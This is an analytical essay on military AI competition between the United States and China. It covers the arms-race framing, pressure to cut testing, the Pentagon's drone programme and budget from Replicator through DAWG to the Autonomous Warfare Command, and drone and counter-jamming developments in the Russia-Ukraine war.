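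Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, object to the word "race". They argue that competition in military AI, unlike the space race to the Moon, has no finish line. A country that gained the lead could make it permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who talk about winning should admit this.

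They also argue that the leader's advances help its rivals catch up. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

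If Arbel and Tokson are right, the United States would lose less by slowing down than officials fear, because China would have fewer American advances to copy. This is one of the better arguments that a single country could slow AI research without waiting for an agreement. China could still make its own discoveries, however, and the argument applies less to deployment, because a Chinese company cannot copy an American army's training or habits.

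Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest details on chips. Both technologies depend on costly factories and on skills that engineers learn on the job. America's lead in computing depends on the same things, so it may last much longer than a lead in algorithms. Arbel and Tokson reply that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese companies to use them more efficiently, and that China is well placed to supply the electricity AI needs.

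Recent evidence suggests that both sides of this argument are partly right. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best public American ones. China has therefore stayed close in quality despite having far less computing power. The shortage may instead limit how many copies of a model its armed forces can run at once.

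A lead of a few months in military AI could help decide a battle over Taiwan fought during those months, even though it would be worth little in a competition lasting fifty years. Neither Washington nor Beijing knows when such a battle might come, so each has a reason to stay ahead all the time. This is probably the best defence of Hegseth's claim that speed wins, but it is still a weak argument for using software that nobody has tested properly.

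### Automation and testing without a spending race

Scharre identifies two dangers that do not depend on how much either country spends. One is that each side will automate more of its forces to match the other's speed. Work, who championed the Third Offset, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". A commander who prefers to keep humans in control might still give up some control, because a slower force could lose before its officers made a decision.

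Scharre compares this to an arms race in biology, where predators and prey evolve to outrun each other and neither gains a lasting advantage. A closer parallel is share trading, where firms automated to beat each other by milliseconds and flash crashes followed. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. No regulator can halt a war, and Scharre told Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that there is no good way to "call timeout".

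The pressure to automate is strongest where seconds decide the outcome, as in defending a ship against missiles. It is much weaker when commanders have time to think, as in choosing next week's targets or planning a campaign. Armed forces also have their own reasons to keep control, since an officer cannot use a weapon effectively without knowing what it will do. Chinese officers who talk to Scharre want to adopt AI but are sceptical of it and want humans to supervise it. The automation Scharre fears could take decades.

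The other danger is that armed forces will cut testing to get a system into service before a rival does. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and loses lift. In April 2000 this effect caused a V-22 crash that killed 19 people.

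The V-22's manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The aircraft therefore shows the harm that haste can do, but it is weak evidence that a foreign rival causes the haste. Budgets and schedules can also lead to cuts in testing. An agreement with China would remove only one reason for those cuts, and Congress could protect testing without any agreement.

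A slow bureaucracy offers little protection against rushed production. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet production began before its first test flight. Armed forces are also used to accidents. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to combat, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces.

AI makes testing harder because a system that learns from examples can fail in situations its developers didn't think to include. In 2019, RAND researchers assessing the Pentagon's use of AI found its testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe and worked properly. Since then, the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing, and Hegseth has put testing on his list of blockers. The 2027 budget request includes money for evaluating AI tools and autonomous systems, though one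 stated purpose is "to expedite delivery".

Each side may also expect the other to be careless. A US national security commission warned in 2021 that China and Russia were likely to field AI with less testing than American systems. Scharre similarly worries that China's armed forces may take more risks because they feel behind or because Xi has told them to deploy something. In 2021, Scharre recommended that governments avoid talking about an "AI arms race", since a country that believes there is a race has more reason to take shortcuts.

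The first serious accident might involve drone boats or aircraft from the two countries meeting in the South China Sea or near Taiwan. If one behaved strangely and caused a collision, neither government could be sure whether the cause was a software fault or an order. Scharre doubts that such an incident would start a war unless a leader was already looking for an excuse, but he thinks leaders might feel they had to respond to look strong.

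## The American drone programme from Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

Between 2023 and 2026, the Pentagon's effort to buy large numbers of cheap drones grew from a small project called Replicator into a plan for a separate military command. The effort began as a response to China, but military offices, contractors, investors and some members of Congress now have their own reasons to keep it going. This makes it a useful test of the theory that arms races are driven by pressures inside each country.

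### Replicator and its successor

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023. She wanted to field thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops in the Pacific. The drones had to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in battle. The Pentagon requested $500 million for the project in its 2025 budget, Task & Purpose reported.

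By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones rather than thousands, according to press reports at the time. The Pentagon kept many of the details secret, so outsiders cannot say exactly how far short the programme fell.

Later that year a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), absorbed the project. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called DAWG a "pathfinder" in a briefing covered by Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. DAWG's staff look for promising drones, test them with the companies that make them, and work on software that coordinates different kinds of machines. The army, navy and air force will run many of the resulting programmes themselves.

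DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* noted in April 2026 that officials had said little about what DAWG had achieved. The public therefore could not check whether DAWG was doing better than Replicator when the Pentagon asked Congress to increase DAWG's budget more than 240-fold.

### Where the $54.6 billion comes from

DAWG received $225.9 million for 2026. The Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for DAWG for 2027, about 3.6 per cent of the department's $1.5 trillion total. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* notes that this is more than the $52.8 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps.

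Some reports give the figure as $53.6 billion, which leaves out $1 billion in the regular budget. The $53.6 billion, about 98 per cent of the request, depends on a special budget bill, known as a reconciliation bill, that Congress may never pass.

The growth is also smaller than it looks, because the request includes work that was mostly funded elsewhere in the 2026 budget. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" the department's oversight of drones and covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. The Pentagon's wider requests for 2026, which DefenseScoop compares with the new ones, are a fairer baseline.

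| What is compared | 2026 | 2027 request | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG alone | $225.9 million received | $54.6 billion | 242 times |
| Drones and autonomy | $13.4 billion requested | $53.6 billion | 4 times |
| Drones, autonomy and defence against drones | $16.5 billion requested | $74.6 billion | 4.5 times |

The budget would quadruple by the measure in the second row. Even if everything in the 2026 request moved into DAWG, it would make up only a quarter of DAWG's proposed budget, and the remaining $40 billion would be an increase. Consolidation explains why DAWG's budget would grow 242-fold instead of fourfold. The third row is less reliable because its 2027 figure includes some munitions.

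DAWG would also have up to five years to spend the money. Spread evenly over five years, the $53.6 billion comes to $10.7 billion a year, less than the Pentagon sought for 2026 alone. If officials used the option to spend it in two years, the average would be $26.8 billion a year. These averages slightly understate the programme's scale, because the Pentagon also takes several years to spend much of its ordinary weapons budget, and it could ask for more in 2028.

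These totals don't show how much would be spent on AI. Hurst's $53.6 billion combines spending on autonomy, the drones themselves and "contested logistics", which means moving supplies under attack. The separate $58.5 billion request covers both AI and military networks.

Hurst defended the use of reconciliation, saying that it gives the Pentagon more freedom over when to spend and that it suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology. The last two reasons conflict, because an armed force that must keep replacing its drones needs money every year. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters alongside Hurst, said that DAWG would not pick one design and buy it forever, because drone technology now changes within weeks.

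The Senate Appropriations Committee made a similar complaint about the whole budget. It argued that companies will not invest in factories based on one-time funding, and that the Pentagon spends such funding slowly. Almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation package, officials had committed only half of its defence funds.

### A command for drones

American military officials and senators moved to create new drone commands during 2026. In April U.S. Southern Command, which is responsible for American forces in Latin America, announced its own in *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). By May the Pentagon was planning a permanent "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would rank below the main joint commands. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed letting the Pentagon create a full command under a four-star officer, according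 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

Hegseth announced such a command, the Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom), on 30 September. It is to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over equipment and personnel that normally belong to the army, navy or air force. Hegseth wants it to both buy and use drones, so that troops and engineers can change a design quickly. He presented this as a lesson from Ukraine (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He also announced new career paths for soldiers who specialise in autonomous weapons.

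A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Hegseth took the name from the battle of 1415, in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in armour. The comparison is odd because the American armed forces are the best funded in the world and are more often the side with expensive equipment.

In a one-page memorandum dated 30 November, the team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for AutoWarCom to begin operating. They gave themselves until 4 December to send the services instructions on robotics careers, until the end of December to discuss new legal powers with Congress, and until 7 January to choose a commander for the president to consider. Vincent (2026) obtained the memorandum and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

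A new unified command needs a law, but West and Strasiser write that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could presumably assemble much of the organisation that way, but he could not give it $53.6 billion. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reported in October that AutoWarCom's start-up money was supposed to come from the same reconciliation bill.

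Some critics think a central command is the wrong design. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, expects many robots to become part of a soldier's personal equipment. In comments published by Common Dreams about the Senate's version, he argued for giving small units control of them. He objects to the bureaucracy, and an army that took his advice might well buy just as many drones.

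### The bill that has not passed

Republicans controlled both houses of Congress throughout 2026, so they did not need Democratic votes for the $350 billion reconciliation package that contains DAWG's money, but they could not agree among themselves. In June Mitch McConnell, the Republican in charge of defence spending in the Senate, said it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no such bill. House Republicans produced a version in July with $60 billion for defence, and the House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the elections, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026).

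If DAWG kept its share of that smaller package, it would receive about $9 billion. It may get even less, because the war with Iran has left munitions shortages that many lawmakers consider more urgent.

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Republicans will then no longer be able to use reconciliation to bypass them, so Donald Trump and Hegseth spent November pressing for a vote. Senate Republicans pledged to try, but they could lose only three of their own senators. On 18 November their leader, John Thune, said it was still an open question whether he had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*.

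Passing the package looked even harder in the House. Santaliz (2026) reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* on 19 November that House Republicans said it had no chance unless it came with spending cuts. They had 16 days left in session, and 14 House Republicans had just missed a vote. Thune was also considering a deal with Democrats. Some Pentagon officials were reportedly already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget, according to Rainey (2026) in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*.

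If the bill failed, DAWG's budget would shrink but the programme would continue. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own defence bill on 16 November, and a summary of that bill lists an extra $3 billion for DAWG in the regular budget. If this is added to the $1 billion already requested there, DAWG would have about $4 billion, which is 7 per cent of what the Pentagon asked for and nearly 18 times what DAWG received in 2026. The same bill includes $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones.

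The Pentagon could also move money from other weapons. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June that if reconciliation failed, officials would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Congress would have to approve any large shift, and members whose districts build crewed aircraft would probably resist. Still, if Congress cut total defence spending, drones could end up with a larger share of it.

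### Who gains from continuing

The new offices are the most obvious domestic interest. Their budget becomes harder to cut once officers have careers in autonomous warfare and a four-star commander argues for it. In Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), lawyers who advise contractors told companies that a permanent command would create "sustained demand". They suggested that the 2027 request was more than a one-time spike, but warned that the funding might not arrive. Hurst, by contrast, had described reconciliation as suited to one-time increases. If the lawyers are right, the command will continue even after the reasons given for its first budget no longer apply.

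Companies have gained influence over what the armed forces will want next. Alongside AutoWarCom, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which is to identify the technologies the American military must master. Its directors include Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of Anduril, a company that makes drones and other autonomous weapons. This access is unusual, but it does not show that either man's companies have received a contract because of it.

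Private investors have also invested heavily in defence technology. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, cites estimates that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Private defence investment of all kinds exceeded $48 billion in 2025, with large sums going to companies that make AI and autonomous drones. JPMorgan Chase, America's largest bank, announced a $10 billion investment plan for national security and related industries.

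Bego attributes this boom largely to the promise of government spending and to interest in what AI can do in battle, so investors at first followed governments. But DAWG's request for a single year is larger than all private defence investment in 2025, and companies that raised money in the hope of such orders have a reason to lobby for them. Bego warns that closer ties between technology companies and armed forces could create a powerful "tech-military complex" and deepen distrust between countries. If that happens, a build-up with domestic causes could provoke foreign rivals into a real arms race.

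The same pressure could affect civilian AI. Large American technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. Investors increasingly doubt that this spending will pay off, and Bego suggests that governments may face pressure to support the market for strategic reasons. Most of that support would go to civilian investment, though a government might well describe it as part of a race with China.

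In Europe, domestic and foreign causes are hard to separate, because a foreign threat helped to create the business interests that now favour more spending. European investors had long avoided weapons companies, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did much to change that. By some estimates, venture investment in AI with both military and civilian uses rose by about 80 per cent in the European Union between 2024 and 2025, from a much lower base than in the United States.

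Some members of Congress have supported the drone programme, while others have blocked its funds and legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a drone command more than three months before Hegseth announced one, and appropriators added drone money to the regular budget. In July, nearly all Senate Democrats voted against advancing the annual defence policy bill, in which the committee had proposed the command. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the bill would enable a war with Iran that Congress had never authorised.

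Opponents of the reconciliation package have mostly talked about the national debt. Some Republican senators also worry that cutting health spending to pay for the package would reopen a fight over Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In Santaliz's and Mesa's accounts, no lawmaker argues that China has slowed down or that the drones do not work. Domestic politics may decide how much the United States spends on drones in 2027, as the domestic explanation predicts, but so far it has mainly held the money back.

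### Barriers to using the drones

A large budget would not necessarily put many autonomous drones into service. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, identifies eight bottlenecks to adoption, using autonomous drones as the main example. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed experts in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities.

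The American military still uses AI mostly to help people process data for intelligence, targeting and supply. Its drones are becoming more autonomous but still need a lot of attention from their pilots. Steckler blames this limited adoption on habits formed over decades of military superiority, slow political and bureaucratic procedures, and a weakened industrial base. An army that has long won with crewed aircraft and heavy armour has little reason to reorganise around cheap machines until it starts losing.

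Money would help with factories, but some of the parts come from China. Steckler finds that mass production would require non-Chinese components that do not yet exist. A programme that began as a way to deter China depends partly on Chinese suppliers, and Beijing could block their exports in a crisis. The armed forces would also have to rewrite their doctrine and change how they organise, train and supply their units.

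Steckler thinks a major war with China would remove most of these barriers, because political leaders would spend freely and approve new weapons quickly. But it might be too late by then, which is an argument for starting early. Evidence of why drones are slow to arrive can therefore also justify a larger budget for them.

Slow adoption therefore gives a rival some reassurance, but it is not the same as restraint. A Chinese planner who sees a $54.6 billion request cannot safely assume that American bureaucracy will waste the money, and may respond before any drones are delivered.

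Steckler thinks testing and oversight need modernising, but that gutting them could endanger soldiers and make them less willing to use the drones. Hegseth's January memorandum on AI lists testing among the "blockers" to eliminate, so it could slow adoption in the long run.

### After the missed target

After Replicator missed its deadline, Pentagon officials moved the project to a new office, asked for over 100 times as much money as they had once requested for Replicator, and then announced a command to take charge of the work. This strongly supports the view that military programmes grow whatever their results.

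Congress, by contrast, does not appear to have rewarded the missed target. DAWG received $225.9 million for 2026, less than half of the $500 million that the Pentagon had requested for Replicator in 2025, although a request and money received are not strictly comparable. So far the failure has led to a much larger request and several new offices, and it will probably lead to a moderately larger budget.

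Factors other than domestic pressure could also explain the larger request. If the Pentagon still believed that it needed thousands of drones to deter China, a shortfall was a reason to try harder. Officials had also seen cheap drones work well in foreign wars. Whitney cited Ukraine when defending the request, and neither he nor Hurst was reported to have mentioned any new Chinese purchase at the briefing. This fits the technological imperative at least as well as it fits a reaction to a rival.

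Officials have released too little about DAWG's testing for outsiders to know whether it has kept buying drones that failed. If it has, that would be stronger evidence of domestic causes.

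## Ukraine, Russia and drones that resist jamming

Pentagon officials who defend a bigger drone budget point to Ukraine, where both armies now use millions of drones. Ukraine made very few when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. It turned to drones because it was short of soldiers and shells and neither side could control the air over the front. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study from March 2025, describes removing soldiers from direct combat as the Ukrainian military's central goal. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that machines increasingly held the front line by February 2026.

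The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from its camera. These drones often cost only several hundred dollars, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Unlike an ordinary shell, an FPV drone can follow a moving vehicle or fly into a trench.

### How many drones, and how much damage they do

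Estimates of Ukrainian production differ, partly because some cover only FPV drones and others cover every type. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), published by the French think tank Ifri, also draws on interviews with soldiers and companies. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by the former Pentagon officials Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, gives lower figures than President Volodymyr Zelensky, whose claim is reported in Struck-Feshchenko (2026), *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. The highest estimate for FPV drones alone comes from Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, in the news agency РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч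 в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*.

| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Who supplies the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 | Molloy |
| 2024 | Over 2 million FPV | Kostiuk and colleagues |
| 2025 | 4.5 million FPV | Molloy |
| 2025 | 4 million of all types | Horowitz and colleagues |
| 2026 | 5 to 6 million of all types (June forecast) | Horowitz and colleagues |
| 2026 | 8 to 9 million FPV | Firsov |
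| 2026 | 10 million a year of all types | Zelensky |

Ukrainian officials have a reason to give high numbers because they are asking allies to pay for more drones. Some figures may also reflect factory capacity rather than deliveries. Molloy estimates that Ukraine used a little over 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 2.4 million in the year, roughly half the 4.5 million in the table. There is little doubt that production has grown. In October 2026 the defence ministry announced that deliveries to its procurement agency had risen almost 3.7-fold, according to Powers (2026) in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*.

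Russia is also expanding its drone production. Ukraine's general staff expected it to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, about 3 million more than in 2025. Russia has not confirmed this estimate.

Most analysts now think drones cause the great majority of casualties at the front. Kostiuk and colleagues put the share at under 10 per cent in 2022 and 70 to 80 per cent by 2025, citing an interview with one Ukrainian drone-platoon commander. Horowitz and colleagues say 75 to 85 per cent. Molloy attributes to drones about 80 per cent of casualties and 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, gave a figure of 95 per cent in September 2026, but he was counting strikes rather than casualties (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Drones film their own attacks, so their hits are easier to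 count than those of shells, which may inflate all these figures somewhat.

Firsov says Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war and now have two to four, because drones can catch almost anyone who moves in the open.

### Radio, jamming and cable

In spring 2022, Ukrainian troops used Mavics, camera drones that the Chinese company DJI sells to the public, to find Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, which disrupt the radio link between pilot and drone with noise. By autumn, Ukrainian units had strengthened the link enough to restore the drones' range and slightly extend it.

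First-person-view (FPV) drones arrived in large numbers in early 2023, and armies began using drones to hit targets as well as find them. Over that year, jammers shrank from several tonnes to between 1 and 30 kilograms, light enough for a soldier or vehicle to carry. Jamming also made more expensive weapons less accurate. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, the accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

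Drone units then moved their radio links to frequencies that the jammers did not cover. Most links used two main bands in 2023. By 2025 they were spread over a much wider range, and Molloy reports that neither army could jam all of it along the whole front. Many units also replaced analogue video, which an enemy could watch by tuning in to the right frequency, with digital video that hops between frequencies. A new frequency never protected a drone for long, because the other side found it and adjusted its jammers. The video signal is still a weak point for both armies, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, since a pilot who loses the picture cannot steer.

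Ukraine's jamming has also become less effective. Russian guided bombs, which aircraft drop from a distance, became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian interference. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attributes this to better satellite-navigation equipment.

Fibre-optic drones have no radio link to jam. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and the video. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built such a drone in 2022 but found the cable far too expensive. On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented the first Russian fibre-optic drones in use. Molloy writes that Ukrainians had replicated the design a week later.

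Ukraine took much longer to match Russia in numbers. Russia used fibre-optic drones on a large scale from August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region, and Ukraine caught up only from mid-2025, according to *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026). The Ukrainian force in Kursk depended on a single supply road, which Russia could watch and attack with these drones despite Ukrainian jamming. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles there than Russia did, and withdrew in March 2025. Kursk probably shows the weapon at its best, because a single road is an unusually easy target, but an advantage of less than a year still helped decide the campaign.

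Neither side has found an electronic way to stop drones controlled through fibre-optic cable. Soldiers shoot at them with shotguns and hang nets over supply roads, and both armies are trying radar and acoustic sensors. The cable makes the drones heavier and slower, and it snags on trees. Their typical range was 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and some have reportedly flown much further since. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes how Russian units also leave them on the ground beside Ukrainian supply roads to wait for traffic. In April 2026, StrategyPage's *Winning* put fibre-optic drones at 32 per cent of Ukraine's drones in daily use and 24 per cent of Russia's, but it gives no source.

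### What terminal guidance adds

Terminal guidance is another way to get round jamming. The pilot picks the target on the screen while the radio link still works, and software then takes over. The simplest versions follow a patch of contrast in the camera image. More advanced ones use machine learning to recognise a type of vehicle, which helps them keep tracking it when smoke or trees get in the way.

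The best-known measurements come from the CSIS study, which found that drones without such software hit their targets about 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and drones with it about 70 to 80 per cent. With the software, a unit that had needed eight or nine drones to destroy a target could often do it with one or two.

I would treat these numbers with some caution because CSIS based them on interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, who want the technology to succeed, rather than on a controlled trial. A drone counted as accurate if it came within a "reasonable radius" rather than striking an exact point. CSIS also says the software makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which matches only the smallest improvement implied by its own ranges.

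Armies would have enough reason to buy the software even if the modest figure is right. If the software triples the hit rate, a guided drone is a better buy than an unguided one as long as it costs less than three times as much. For a $500 drone, that leaves up to $1,000 for the extra equipment. Armies also have more reason to buy it as jamming improves. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, told Euromaidan Press that the percentage of drones reaching their targets was constantly falling.

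AI-guided drones were rare until recently. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Ukraine's drone boom therefore involved little AI, at least until the end of 2024. As late as June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, published a paper titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

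By 2026 the software was common. The military journalist David Axe dates its large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on larger "middle-strike" drones, which can reach about 150 miles behind the front (*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, July 2026). Forces News also described large-scale use in *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* (May 2026). It is unclear what share of all drones carried the software.

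Axe thinks guided middle-strike drones may prove decisive because they repeatedly hit Russian supply convoys from the spring of 2026. Other evidence shows that such attacks increased but does not closely link the increase to AI. ISW found footage of 41 Ukrainian medium-range strikes in January 2026, 61 in February and 115 in March, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones* (2026). The rise began in late 2025, before the guided drones Axe describes were common, so attacks on Russian radars and jammers and the use of more drones probably account for part of it.

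Russia has also added automatic guidance to the Lancet, a drone that circles over an area until its operator finds a target. Beskrestnov told the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that he had examined another drone, apparently Russian, that sent and received no signals and could find and attack targets on its own. If it worked as he described, it was an autonomous weapon. Ukraine still seemed to be ahead in mid-2026, and this lead may last longer than others. Either army can copy captured hardware within weeks, according to CSIS, but encrypted software takes much longer to reconstruct. The software also needs regular retraining because both armies keep changing their camouflage and decoys.

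### How much still depends on pilots

Drones still depend mostly on human pilots. A Ukrainian guidance system called the TFL-1 can continue an attack without a radio link, but only after a person has chosen the target. In September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. Guidance has made the job easier to learn, since soldiers need between 30 minutes and a day to learn the automatic functions but many hours of practice to fly by hand.

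Both armies hunt each other's drone pilots because they are so valuable. Molloy concludes that drone pilots have become the most sought-after targets at the front, much as radio operators were in earlier wars. A good pilot may fly hundreds of drones, so Russia has an obvious reason to kill the pilot rather than shoot down one drone.

AI also helps people decide where to send drones. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, told the BBC that software analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. The results feed into Delta, a digital map of the battlefield that soldiers can open on a phone. Kostiuk and colleagues think this kind of analysis has been more useful to Ukraine than autonomy, because it lets forces attack a target within minutes of finding it instead of days.

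Drones also have limits that better software may not remove. In November 2025, several days of thick fog let a Russian column that drones would normally have destroyed reach Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine. And an army still needs soldiers, or at least ground robots, to hold a position it has taken.

### Interceptors and groups of drones

Because cables and guidance software defeat jamming, both armies have returned to physically destroying drones. In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit used an FPV drone to bring down a fixed-wing drone for the first time. Ukraine made about 100,000 specialised interceptor drones in 2025 and was receiving 1,500 a day in early 2026, a rate of about 550,000 a year. They cost between $1,000 and $5,000 each, while air-defence missiles can cost millions. Their main targets are Russian reconnaissance drones and Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia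 sends against Ukrainian cities.

The 412th Nemesis Brigade, a Ukrainian unit that specialises in this work, credits interceptors with one in three of the Russian air targets destroyed over Ukraine, though it has an interest in a high figure. Molloy reports that Ukraine stopped 92 per cent of Shaheds in May 2026 by all methods combined. Interceptors are much less effective without radar, because their pilots cannot find a distant drone at night or in fog. Since March 2026, some pilots have flown interceptors from hundreds of kilometres away.

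Russia developed its own interceptors, which forced Ukrainian units to find new ways to protect their reconnaissance drones. It is also building faster attack drones. In September 2026 Zelensky said that Ukrainian intelligence had obtained documents showing that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Jet-powered drones would be harder for today's interceptors to catch, so Ukraine's advantage against the slower Shaheds may not last much beyond 2027.

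Coordinated drone groups are the least developed step. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, trained on data from more than 82,000 combat missions, lets several drones coordinate their routes and timing after a person sets the objective. Units using it usually fly three to eight drones at once. Soldiers at the front told Kostiuk and colleagues that larger groups would overload the radio network and cost too much, and that the fighting changes too quickly for the software. Russia has also experimented with groups, but neither army has gained a clear lead.

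Attacks that look fully robotic can still need many people. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS points out that people controlled all the machines remotely.

### Why neither side can stop

An army that fails to match its enemy's latest improvement in drones or jamming loses soldiers and vehicles until it catches up, as Ukraine did in Kursk. The losses come quickly because the armies fight every day. Once a Ukrainian unit's jammers stop working against Russian drones, the drones can hit the next supply truck. In peacetime, a government can postpone a purchase and hope that its rival's new weapon is never used.

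Secrecy makes restraint difficult in peacetime, but it is a smaller problem in this war because each side learns about the other's new drones by being attacked with them, and can often examine the wreckage. Faster detection would make a deal easier between peaceful rivals, but not between two armies trying to destroy each other. A halt would probably have to be part of a ceasefire. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that Ukraine's better drones have made a settlement more likely, because Vladimir Putin refuses to negotiate.

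The drone contest partly fits the reaction term in Richardson's equations, under which a country builds faster the more its rival has. In December 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, set a goal for 2027 of more FPV drones than Russia and several times as many long-range ones (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian defense minister sets goals for 2027*). Both countries cannot outnumber each other at once, and if each aimed for 10 per cent more than the other, every full round of replies would raise both targets by 21 per cent.

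Lack of money is the main limit on Ukraine's military buildup. Khmara said the army needed €150 billion for 2027 and had found €110 billion. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that Ukraine has $25 billion to $40 billion of unused capacity to make weapons. Foreign aid eases the shortage. The European Union planned to lend Ukraine €90 billion over two years, with €6 billion of it for drones. In Richardson's terms, this aid reduces Ukraine's fatigue because other countries fund part of its spending.

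Richardson's model fits less well in other ways. Its x and y describe arsenals that last, whereas Ukraine uses up hundreds of thousands of drones each month. More importantly, Ukraine is reacting to an invasion as well as to Russian drones. If Russia stopped using drones but kept sending infantry, Ukraine would still need millions of its own. Much of Ukraine's production therefore belongs in the model's grievance term rather than the reaction term. The exchange over jamming is a purer case of action and reaction, because guidance software and fibre-optic cable would have had far less appeal without jamming.

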